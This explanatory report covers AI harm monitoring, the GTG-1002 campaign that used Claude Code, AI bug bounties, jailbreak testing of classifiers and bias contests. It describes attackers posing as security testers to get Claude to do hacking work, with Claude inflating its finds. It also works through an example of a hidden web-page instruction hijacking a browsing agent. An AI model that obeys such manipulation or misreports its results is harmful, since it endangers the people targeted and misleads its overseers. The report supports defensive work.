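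No company had published complete figures, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all US chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million a week by December 2025. They then used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often chatbots responded badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

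The totals are uncertain, and the estimated number of harmful conversations is probably too high because OpenAI's tests used particularly challenging conversations. ChatGPT is also a poor guide to companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The trend is more reliable than the totals if these errors stayed about the same in both years. The authors had medium confidence in the trend. Their simulation gave a 58.6% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 9.8% probability that both rose. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

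News-based databases recorded only a tiny fraction of these conversations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries described broad patterns rather than single events, so the authors' software estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was sixfold when measured by entries and at least five-thousandfold when measured using the estimated number of conversations.

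Adjusting for exposure shows whether safeguards are improving, but the total number of bad responses still matters when they could cause permanent harm, such as a death. On these estimates, chatbots responded badly in 1.6 million more conversations in 2025 than in 2024, even though the rate of bad responses fell.

The method does not work for every harm. When Mengesha and colleagues tried it on cyberattacks, they could not classify the trend because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported.

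### The GTG-1002 campaign

Much of the public evidence about AI-assisted cyberattacks therefore comes from companies' own investigations. In the case of the break-ins with Claude Code, for example, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating. It banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. On 13 November it published its findings and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002.

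Anthropic reported that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping to test defences. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. Claude sometimes said it had found passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

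The individual tasks looked legitimate, but the sustained activity eventually led to detection. By then the attackers had stolen data. Banning their accounts ended those accounts' access to Claude but could not recover the data. Anthropic also found evidence that the attackers had passed their access to some victims' systems to other teams, which a ban would not undo. Anthropic did not say when the first break-in happened, so outsiders can't calculate the exposure window.

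Several experts doubted parts of this account. In BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender said that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as malicious files or internet addresses that help other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. The Chinese embassy in the US denied involvement.

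Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared these indicators privately with organisations that had agreements with it. He attributed the campaign to China partly because it resembled earlier Chinese operations and partly because the group worked mostly from nine to six, with no weekends. He said there was also evidence he could not disclose.

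The claim about how much work Claude did is harder to assess. Klein acknowledged that people had built the software that coordinated the attack, which he called the hardest part, and had reviewed Claude's work at each stage. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, said the campaign looked more like advanced automation under human direction than true autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but the degree to which AI had coordinated them was new.

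Anthropic originally referred to thousands of requests per second in its summary, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

These doubts weaken the 80–90% figure and the attribution more than they weaken the claim that monitoring found a real campaign. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than the "high confidence" it expressed in its original summary. Anthropic also wrote that every type of attacker it had investigated since was now using the same approach.

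### Privacy, exempt customers and trust

Monitoring can expose conversations that people expected to be private. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing their names does not always protect them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity in an incident report could help someone identify a user. *CanaryBench* (2026) tests whether grouped summaries leak private details, and *CLIOPATRA* examines the same problem in Clio.

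A developer can reply that software does most of the reading and that staff open only the conversations it flags. How much privacy this preserves depends on how many false alarms reach the staff. In the example of 100 million conversations, staff would open about 100,000 harmless conversations a day if they relied on the detector alone, and about 1,000 if a second model checked its alarms. Better filtering therefore saves work and also protects privacy, though not completely.

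Some business customers have contracts that forbid the developer from keeping their data. A hospital, for example, might refuse to use a hosted model without such a contract. But without stored conversations, the developer cannot review an account's history or, after discovering a fault, search old answers to find the people affected.

The developer can still run a classifier on each message without storing it, and the hospital can keep and monitor its own records. Rao and colleagues mention monitoring tools that run entirely inside the organisation using the AI. These tools work well if the customer is honest and has competent staff, but badly if the customer is the attacker or someone has stolen its access key. A developer could therefore vet customers before exempting them, and withhold its most dangerous capabilities from those it can't monitor.

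Outsiders depend on a company to report what its own monitoring finds, and the company may hide embarrassing failures or exaggerate a threat to attract attention. The BBC pointed out that AI and security companies both benefit from publicity about AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic can also see only how people use Claude, so its reports contain no direct evidence about attacks that use other companies' models.

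Other organisations can check some of these reports. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian group that hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to steal data from guests, and Microsoft had published a report on the method in July. Anthropic also named the group's malware and included a section for indicators of compromise, which Beaumont had found missing from the earlier report. Such checks help with attacks that a company discloses, but much less with faults it has missed or kept quiet about, unless someone outside finds them.

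## What do AI companies' bug bounties pay for, and what have they found?

AI companies' bug bounties pay mostly for security holes and attacks that hijack AI agents, and less often for harmful answers. OpenAI had rewarded more than 400 security reports by March 2026, but only six reports to its newer Safety Bug Bounty by June 2026. A company's rules strongly affect these numbers, because few people look for faults they won't be paid to find.

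### The rules of a bounty

The most important rule is the scope, the list of products and faults that qualify for a reward. Suppose a delivery company pays only for faults that expose customers' addresses. A hunter who notices that the company's chatbot gives dangerous advice about damaged batteries can report it but will earn nothing, so she has little reason to test further.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. About 40% ran a paid bounty, and 36% had no public channel for reporting faults. Only 48 mentioned AI-specific faults. The table shows how many times their policies accepted or excluded some of these faults.

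| Fault | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 public incidents involving these companies. Most concerned harmful content, while the companies' policies concentrated on technical security. The real mismatch may be smaller, because the incidents came from a public database and a chatbot's shocking answer is more likely to make the news than a stolen access key. Still, in 2025 most bounties offered little for harmful content, the kind of fault the public heard about most.

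A company also has to decide who may take part. An open bounty attracts more people but also more useless reports. If the test involves questions about biological weapons, it makes sense to admit only people with relevant experience, but the company then misses talented amateurs it didn't think to invite.

Hunters usually have to give enough detail for staff to reproduce the fault. Because an AI system's answers vary, the company has to decide how often a fault must appear before it counts.

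The reward has to cover the hours hunters spend finding nothing. A hunter who could earn $60 an hour elsewhere and expects to find one fault in every 100 hours would need about $6,000 per fault to match her usual income. Some people hunt for the challenge or the credit, so a company can pay less, but they will probably spend less time hunting.

Other rules protect customers while hunters work. OpenAI runs its security bounty through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for others, and requires hunters to use only their own accounts. Hunters who come across someone else's data must stop, report the fault and delete any copies. They must also keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team releases them. In return, OpenAI offers some protection from legal action.

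### One report from discovery to payment

Suppose Ines, a freelance security researcher, suspects that a web page could hijack an OpenAI agent that browses for users. She opens two accounts and puts a made-up address book in one of them. She hides an instruction on a page she owns and asks the agent to summarise the page. In 13 of 20 attempts, the agent sends the address book to her second account.

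That is a success rate of 65%. When OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March, it required this kind of hijacking to work at least 50% of the time, so her report qualifies. She submits the page, a record of all 20 attempts and an explanation of how an attacker could use the fault to steal private information.

OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the report and decide which of the two bounties it belongs to. They check whether anyone reported the fault before Ines, because OpenAI credits only the first person to report it. They repeat the attack and rate its severity on Bugcrowd's standard scale, and they can adjust the rating for the likely effect on OpenAI. If they lower it, they must explain why to Ines in detail.

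Even if Ines's report is accepted and earns her $1,000, she can't publish her findings until OpenAI agrees, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving a report. These rules come from the security bounty, but SecurityWeek reports that the Safety Bug Bounty follows the same ones with several additions.

Ines could do everything properly and still earn nothing if another researcher had reported the fault a day earlier, or if the attack worked in only nine of twenty attempts by OpenAI's staff.

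### What the main programmes offer

The table compares the main programmes. Google's terms are from June 2026 and Microsoft's from 2025.

| Programme | What it pays for | Notable terms | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Security holes in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Bonuses for clear, reproducible reports | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account bans | Excludes jailbreaks | $7,500 |
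| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| Google's AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of users' data, theft of models | Excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations | $20,000 |
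| Microsoft's AI bounties | Flaws in AI systems, such as inputs that reliably cause highly unexpected outputs | A separate severity scale for AI flaws | Depends on severity |

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical faults more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now starts from a base reward and multiplies it by up to three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the multipliers as 1.30 for a fault in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The third bonus rewards hunters who have contributed to the programme for longer, and OpenAI's largest example implies that it can also reach 1.15:

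$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* describes a less extreme example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which matches the result of applying the same three bonuses to a base of $30,000. Both sums are illustrative, and OpenAI has not said that it paid either.

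The Safety Bug Bounty pays far less, with a maximum of $7,500 at its launch, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. One possible reason is that a single security hole can expose millions of accounts, and criminals may also be willing to pay for it. But a hijacked agent can leak the same private messages, and the harm to the victim is probably the same whichever of OpenAI's two bounties covers the fault.

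OpenAI and Anthropic pay more for universal jailbreaks that reveal dangerous biological information. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into a continuing private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants try to get answers to a set of harmful biological questions, and the reward depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of the safeguards on its latest model. It also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects their attempts.

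Bounties for flaws in AI models are fairly new. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared what seven companies offered. It listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks, and it listed no bounty for model flaws at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

Anthropic has since invited reports of jailbreaks that could help hackers misuse its Claude Fable 5 model. It drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 to judge these reports. Staff score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers could learn about it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, they rate it 0 without scoring the other three factors.

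Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a security hole from 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect the hole. Staff can also raise a rating if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, which makes sense because attackers would have longer to use it.

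### What OpenAI's hunters have found

Published counts of the flaws found through OpenAI's security bounty differ mainly because journalists recorded them on different dates. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported 14 flaws within a day of the program's launch in April 2023, with an average reward of $1,287.50. The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported that OpenAI had accepted 50 by mid-June and that the average reward had fallen to about $786. *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (Abdullahi) gave a total of 209 in March 2025. A year later, Infosecurity Magazine reported 409 and Quinn reported 417, with an average reward of $590.95 over the previous three months.

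Most of the rewarded faults were probably minor, because the average reward was near the bottom of the $200 to $6,500 range that OpenAI's older rules set for ordinary rewards. But finding one serious fault can matter more than finding hundreds of minor ones. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI paid $5,000 to a firm called Parameter Labs for finding a way to read private chats.

The Safety Bug Bounty has rewarded far fewer reports. Quinn found two a few days after its launch, with an average reward of $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, counted six. The average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum.

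### Why the easy faults come first

Even when a bounty is generous, hunters find fewer new faults each over time. Suppose a new programme attracts 100 hunters, and each has a 10% chance of finding an easy fault and a 0.1% chance of finding a hard one. About ten hunters will find the easy fault, but the company will pay only one of them. The chance that anyone finds the hard fault is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

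With 1,000 hunters, the chance of finding the hard fault rises to 63%. But about 100 of them will find the easy fault, and all but one of those will earn nothing. Their reports still take up the company's time, because staff have to read each one to recognise it as a duplicate.

Hunters therefore have reason to join a programme in its first few days, before anyone has reported the easy faults, and to leave once most of their finds are duplicates. The company can attract them back by raising its rewards or releasing new products, which bring new faults. OpenAI's bonus for recent features encourages hunters to look where easy faults are most likely to remain.

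OpenAI's counts fit this pattern reasonably well. After the 14 flaws on the first day, OpenAI accepted about 17 a month through its security bounty until mid-June 2023, then about seven a month until March 2025. That month, it raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (OpenAI, *Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025), and over the next year the rate returned to about 17 a month. The higher reward may have helped, but OpenAI also released many new products that year and hunters had better AI tools, so the counts can't show which of these mattered most.

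One can also learn little from the number of people who sign up. More than 4,500 researchers had registered when OpenAI had accepted 50 reports, or about one report for every 90 researchers, and some of those researchers may never have tested anything.

Piao and colleagues cite earlier studies of ordinary software that found bounties increase the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work.

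### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has used bounties to test Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations against written principles about what content to allow. The classifiers focus on a few severe harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against safeguards it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*).

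Anthropic later reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the classifiers. None of them found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but this version refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic revised it and estimated that, compared with a model without classifiers, the new version would raise the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%.

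In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the revised version for a week. It reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, including one who used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

The public may have succeeded partly because the test was open to everyone, but the public test also had more participants, fewer questions and a version of the classifiers that allowed more requests. The two tests show that 3,000 hours without a successful attack on one version can't guarantee the safety of the next.

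Three months later, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against another unreleased version. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company then moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since raised the top reward to $35,000. The increase could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that Anthropic expects them to do more damage as its models improve.

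Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This is limited evidence because the public had had only about three days to look for one. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and suspended access for all users on 12 June because of US export controls.

### Should an attack have to work half the time?

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that OpenAI's 50% rule is far too strict, because an attack that rarely works can still do serious damage. Suppose someone emails a hidden instruction to 10,000 people whose AI agents read their messages, and it works 2% of the time. The attacker would hijack 200 agents, even though the success rate is far below the threshold. If those agents leaked medical letters, nobody could reverse the harm to the 200 patients.

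The rule helps OpenAI's staff confirm that a fault exists and, later, that they have fixed it. For a fault that appears 2% of the time, they would need about 150 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that a fix had worked. However, software can run those attempts automatically, so the need for repeated testing is a weak reason to reject a report of a serious fault.

OpenAI's detailed rules are also more flexible than its announcement. The critique quotes a provision that allows "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact, provided the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. A researcher who reads only the announcement may not submit such an exploit.

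Whether an attack meets a fixed threshold also depends partly on luck. An attack with a true success rate of 55% will succeed fewer than ten times in about a quarter of sets of twenty attempts. It would be fairer to ask hunters to report the success rate and the number of attempts, and to base the reward on how much harm the attack could do at that rate.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Companies give several reasons for refusing to pay for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote Google's explanation that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI's older security rules excluded problems with a model's behaviour because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

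Google's first reason works well for a user who tricks a chatbot into swearing at him, but badly for one who wants help poisoning someone else, because the victim was never part of the session. The critique makes a similar point and argues that companies should at least pay for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information.

A company can correct a particular jailbreak, but the fix can disrupt other users' work, so the claim that nobody can fix jailbreaks directly is partly true. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

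OpenAI and Anthropic limit their largest jailbreak rewards to universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats. This avoids the thousands of reports about rude jokes and information that anyone could find with a search engine, which a company would receive if it paid for every jailbreak. Biological threats are a reasonable place to start, since a jailbreak in this area could contribute to deaths, which no later correction can reverse.

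It leaves out other serious harms, such as a jailbreak that helps a man track down his former wife. OpenAI may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. It decides these cases individually, so a bug hunter can't know in advance whether the work will be paid.

### Secrecy, low pay and rejected reports

Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has resolved it. OpenAI's Bio Bounty also requires a non-disclosure agreement.

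The case for secrecy is strong when a working jailbreak could reveal how to make a biological weapon, but weaker for basic facts about the programme. Anthropic could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent, the number of successful jailbreaks and how long each one took to fix. This would not help an attacker, and it would give outsiders a much better idea of how well the safeguards work.

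The lack of information also makes it hard to interpret the six rewards from OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. The critique lists three possible explanations. OpenAI's systems may already be robust, which its author considers most likely. Too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders would need to know how many reports OpenAI received, and why it rejected the others, to choose between these explanations.

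The critique dates the programme from July 2025, but OpenAI announced its public launch on 25 March 2026. Six rewards in about three months would be less surprising than six in nearly a year. Even so, $250 is very little for a skilled researcher who may have spent several days on a report.

The critique recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, leaving out anything an attacker could use. This would help hunters avoid wasted work and judge whether a company treats people fairly. Piao and colleagues note that earlier research on bug hunters found frequent complaints about slow responses, limited feedback and disagreements over severity, so these problems are not unique to AI.

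### Reports written by machines

AI tools have made it much easier to write a convincing report about a fault that doesn't exist. According to Clubic, this contributed to the closure in January 2026 of a bounty run by curl, a free program that many other programs use to transfer data over the internet. The project had received a surge of unreliable reports, including some generated with AI.

Suppose a small project receives 20 reports a month, five of them genuine. If each report takes an hour to check, the volunteers spend four hours per real fault. If AI tools raise the total to 200 reports, eight of them genuine, the volunteers spend 25 hours per real fault. They find three more faults a month but spend 180 more hours checking reports. A person who submits a false report loses almost nothing and might win a reward.

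A company can discourage these reports by asking for proof that the fault is real. OpenAI's 15% bonus for high-quality reports rewards hunters who demonstrate a fault reliably, though Clubic notes that OpenAI has not presented the bonus as a response to machine-written reports. Piao and colleagues found two companies whose policies address researchers' own use of AI, for example by requiring them to disclose it. Disclosure may help staff decide what to check first, but a dishonest hunter can leave it out.

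AI can also help companies handle the reports they receive. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, and the Effective Altruism Forum critique suggests that companies could use models to grade reports. If a model wrongly rejected a serious report, the fault would remain, so people would still need to check a sample of the rejections.

Some machine-assisted reports are genuine and valuable. Anthropic uses its models to find faults in other organisations' software, and it agrees on a workable rate with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that the company increasingly sees different models find the same faults. As a result, bounty programmes receive more duplicate reports, and more hunters go unpaid for good work.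 An attacker with a similar model may also have found a fault before a hunter reports it.

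## How are faults reported when no company bounty covers them?

Someone who finds a fault that no bounty covers can enter a one-off contest, write to the developer, or report it to a public database or an organisation that coordinates fixes. Governments also require companies to report some serious incidents. Reports of bias usually need another route because most company bounties don't pay for them, even though developers can often correct bias after release.

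### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter once cropped the photos in people's feeds around the part that a model predicted viewers would look at first. In autumn 2020 users complained that the model favoured white faces. Kayser-Bril recalls in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that it repeatedly cropped Barack Obama out of an image that also showed a white politician. Twitter tested the model, confirmed that it didn't treat everyone equally, and in May 2021 began to show ordinary photos uncropped.

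Twitter then invited the public to look for biases its own staff had missed. It billed the contest as the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias, according to Tech Brew (2021). For a week from 30 July, anyone could download the model and the cropping code, design a test for harm and submit the results. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty and warned that it would reject any bias report sent to the security program (Twitter, 2021).

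The organisers found the scoring rules the hardest part to write. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that the rules had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms nobody had thought of. The organisers assigned different points to different types of harm, and paid particular attention to representational harms, in which a system demeans or overlooks a group of people. Judges graded both the code and each entrant's explanation of why the problem mattered.

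More than 30 individuals and teams entered, including a high school student. The winner built a tool that altered a face until the model was more likely to keep it in the picture. The altered faces tended to be younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. Other prizewinners found that the model rarely chose people with white hair, and that it more often chose English than Arabic script in memes and lighter-skinned emojis than darker ones. Several entrants found similar harms independently, which makes those findings more credible.

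Twitter said it would use the scoring rules in its internal risk assessments. It also warned other companies that their cropping models might have the same biases, because its own model was trained on publicly available eye-tracking data. But the contest probably changed little for Twitter's users, since the company had started removing the crop two months earlier.

The cropping model was also an easy system to open to the public. Kayser-Bril points out that it was relatively unimportant, and that users could already have tested it by posting pictures from a dummy account. He thought it would have meant much more to open the algorithms that order people's feeds or choose their adverts. A bad crop is easy to undo, because the company can show the whole picture, but someone rejected by a biased hiring system may never learn that she was treated unfairly. The contest is good evidence that outsiders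 can find biases quickly, but weak evidence that companies will pay them to examine the systems where bias does most damage.

### Why bias is harder to prove than a security hole

A researcher can often prove a security hole with one demonstration, such as logging in to a stranger's account without the password. One unfair result from an AI system proves much less, because it could be due to chance.

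Suppose a hunter suspects that a hiring tool favours men. She submits 20 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, and the tool ranks the man higher in 12 of them. This isn't convincing, because a tool that ranked each pair at random would still put the man first in at least 12 pairs about one time in four. The same 60% rate across 200 pairs would be convincing, because random ranking would put the man first in at least 120 of them only about three times in 1,000.

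She could also mislead the company by accident if she tests many groups and reports only the one that looks bad. If she makes 20 unrelated comparisons, each with a 5% chance of suggesting bias where none exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. So the company needs to see all her tests, including those that found nothing.

Even perfect data may not settle whether a system is unfair. Suppose the tool shortlists 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. The hunter calls this bias, but the employer replies that the tool shortlists men and women with the required licence at the same rate. Both may be right about the numbers, so staff have to decide which comparison matters before deciding whether to pay her, and they may prefer the one that makes the product look fair.

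The people best placed to notice a bias may have nobody to report it to. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team behind the contest, said in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* that companies often respond only to the loudest complaints, and that affected groups have no contacts inside them.

Companies have less financial reason to pay for reports of bias than for reports of security flaws. Kayser-Bril argues that good security attracts customers, and that having to disclose data breaches gives companies a reason to prevent them. The people harmed by a biased system are often not its paying customers. He also thought the agencies that enforce discrimination law lacked the money and expertise to examine algorithms, although some European countries were beginning to build that expertise when he wrote in 2021.

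Twitter paid $7,000 in total to five winners, or $1,400 each on average, and nothing to about 25 other entrants. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with an average of over $10,000 for a security bug. The gap depends heavily on which security bounty is used for comparison, since OpenAI's average reward has been far lower. The stronger complaint is that a contest with five prizes leaves most participants unpaid, even if some found real biases.

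### The Algorithmic Justice League's study

In January 2022, five researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies harms from AI, examined whether bounties could work for such harms. They interviewed people who run bounties, reviewed earlier research and studied the Twitter contest in detail (AIhub, *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?*, 2022).

Companies had already begun to extend bounties beyond security, but without agreed methods. The Algorithmic Justice League cites Rockstar Games, which used a bounty to find systematic errors in the software that flags cheating players. Google and Facebook had set up similar programmes for reporting data abuse.

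The researchers cautioned against copying security bug bounties without a team to handle the reports. A security team has staff to triage reports and assign someone to fix each fault. A company with no equivalent team for bias may pay for an excellent report and then do nothing with it.

The researchers also worried about who would take part. A tenant who has watched a screening system reject her neighbours may understand the harm better than a programmer, but she can't enter a contest that accepts only code. They recommended recruiting community advocates as well as technical experts, and paying everyone fairly. They saw many existing bounties as outsourcing in which people might work for nothing.

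Companies usually pay the platforms that run bounties, and the researchers' most important criticism was that this inclines the platforms to favour the companies when deciding whether to release a report. Secrecy matters more for bias than for many security holes. Customers may not need to know exactly how a login fault worked once the company has fixed it, but a rejected job applicant needs to know that the system was biased before she can ask for another review.

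### The 2024 trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, researchers tried a much broader kind of bounty at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 reports. Participants earned $7,400 of the $10,000 prize pool.

The participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers. At the event, a flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the system's stated purpose and scope. The organisers wrote a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. Participants had to show that one of these claims was wrong.

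Staff judged each report on three questions. Was the problem important? Did the evidence support it? And did the behaviour contradict the model card?

These questions led to a dispute about what a single failure proves. Many participants were used to computer security, so they submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had demonstrated a known type of failure once without showing that it happened systematically. A language model will sometimes give a bad answer, and one example can't show that it does so more often than its documentation claims.

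One security engineer was frustrated by these rejections, and the judges changed the rules partly because of submissions like his. They began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one. This encouraged people to continue, but it also made it profitable to produce jailbreaks in bulk. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks. The engineer was annoyed again, but after several conversations with the judges he learned to build a broader case. He won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, and his total of $2,350 was nearly a third of all the money paid out.

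In an account on AI Village's website, another participant, Dustin Farley, describes how he prepared a report. He went to the judges' table to ask what a model card was and whether he needed statistics. He then added nine more prompts, calculated the percentage of wrong answers and identified the part of the card he disputed.

The judges and participants also disagreed about what counted as harmful. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on why the user wants it, and a picture of a religious figure may be illegal in one country and ordinary in another. McGregor and colleagues had legal experts on hand, but expected a company with a wider range of users to need many more kinds of specialist. They recommended that a company consider forbidding any use for which it can't judge reports.

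Some corrections were weaker than the reports that prompted them. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice and invented some of it, although its model card implied that it could support this use. In response, the organisers changed the card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm from responsible users much less likely, but the model would still invent cases for a lawyer who hadn't read the card. Because OLMo is an open-weight model, its developer also couldn't make anyone replace an old copy of the card.

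While processing the reports about WildGuard, staff realised that they had connected the two models more permissively than they intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of refusing the request itself, so OLMo could still answer. Testing either model by itself would not have revealed this fault.

The software recorded every prompt and answer, which reduced the problem of selective evidence because a participant couldn't show the judges ten failures and hide ninety successes. Spot checks found several reports whose claims didn't match the data. Judging took a lot of time, since each of the 200 reports needed something like a small scientific review. Many participants also needed one-to-one help, which a company with thousands of reports would struggle to provide.

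### How the exercises have changed

The 2024 event was the second in a series hosted by AI Village, a volunteer group. In its announcement, the group said that participants in 2023 had looked for single examples of bad behaviour. In 2024 it asked for proper evaluations instead, which made the reports more useful to developers but harder for beginners to write.

The organisers later concluded that an annual event was not enough. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reports that they called for a shared system for tracking AI flaws, modelled on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software security flaws. Such a system would let developers learn from flaws found in each other's models.

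AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* describes plans for a third exercise, held online, that would reward people for finding errors and gaps in the evaluations themselves. This could be a good use of outsiders' time, because a faulty evaluation can make every model tested with it look safer than it is.

### Reporting one flaw to several developers

Outside these events, a researcher often has to work out where to send a report. Suppose she finds a hidden instruction that hijacks AI agents from four companies. She may have to find four forms, learn four sets of rules and describe the attack four times. If she stops after the first report, the other three companies' customers remain exposed unless the first company passes the report on.

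Companies may not respond even when someone reports a fault to them. Piao and colleagues cite the case of researchers who told several providers of language software that a single invisible character could disrupt their models. The researchers received little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed three remedies. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. A shared system would send each report to everyone the flaw affected.

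In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of that system. They first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, public databases and government agencies. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with their competitors.

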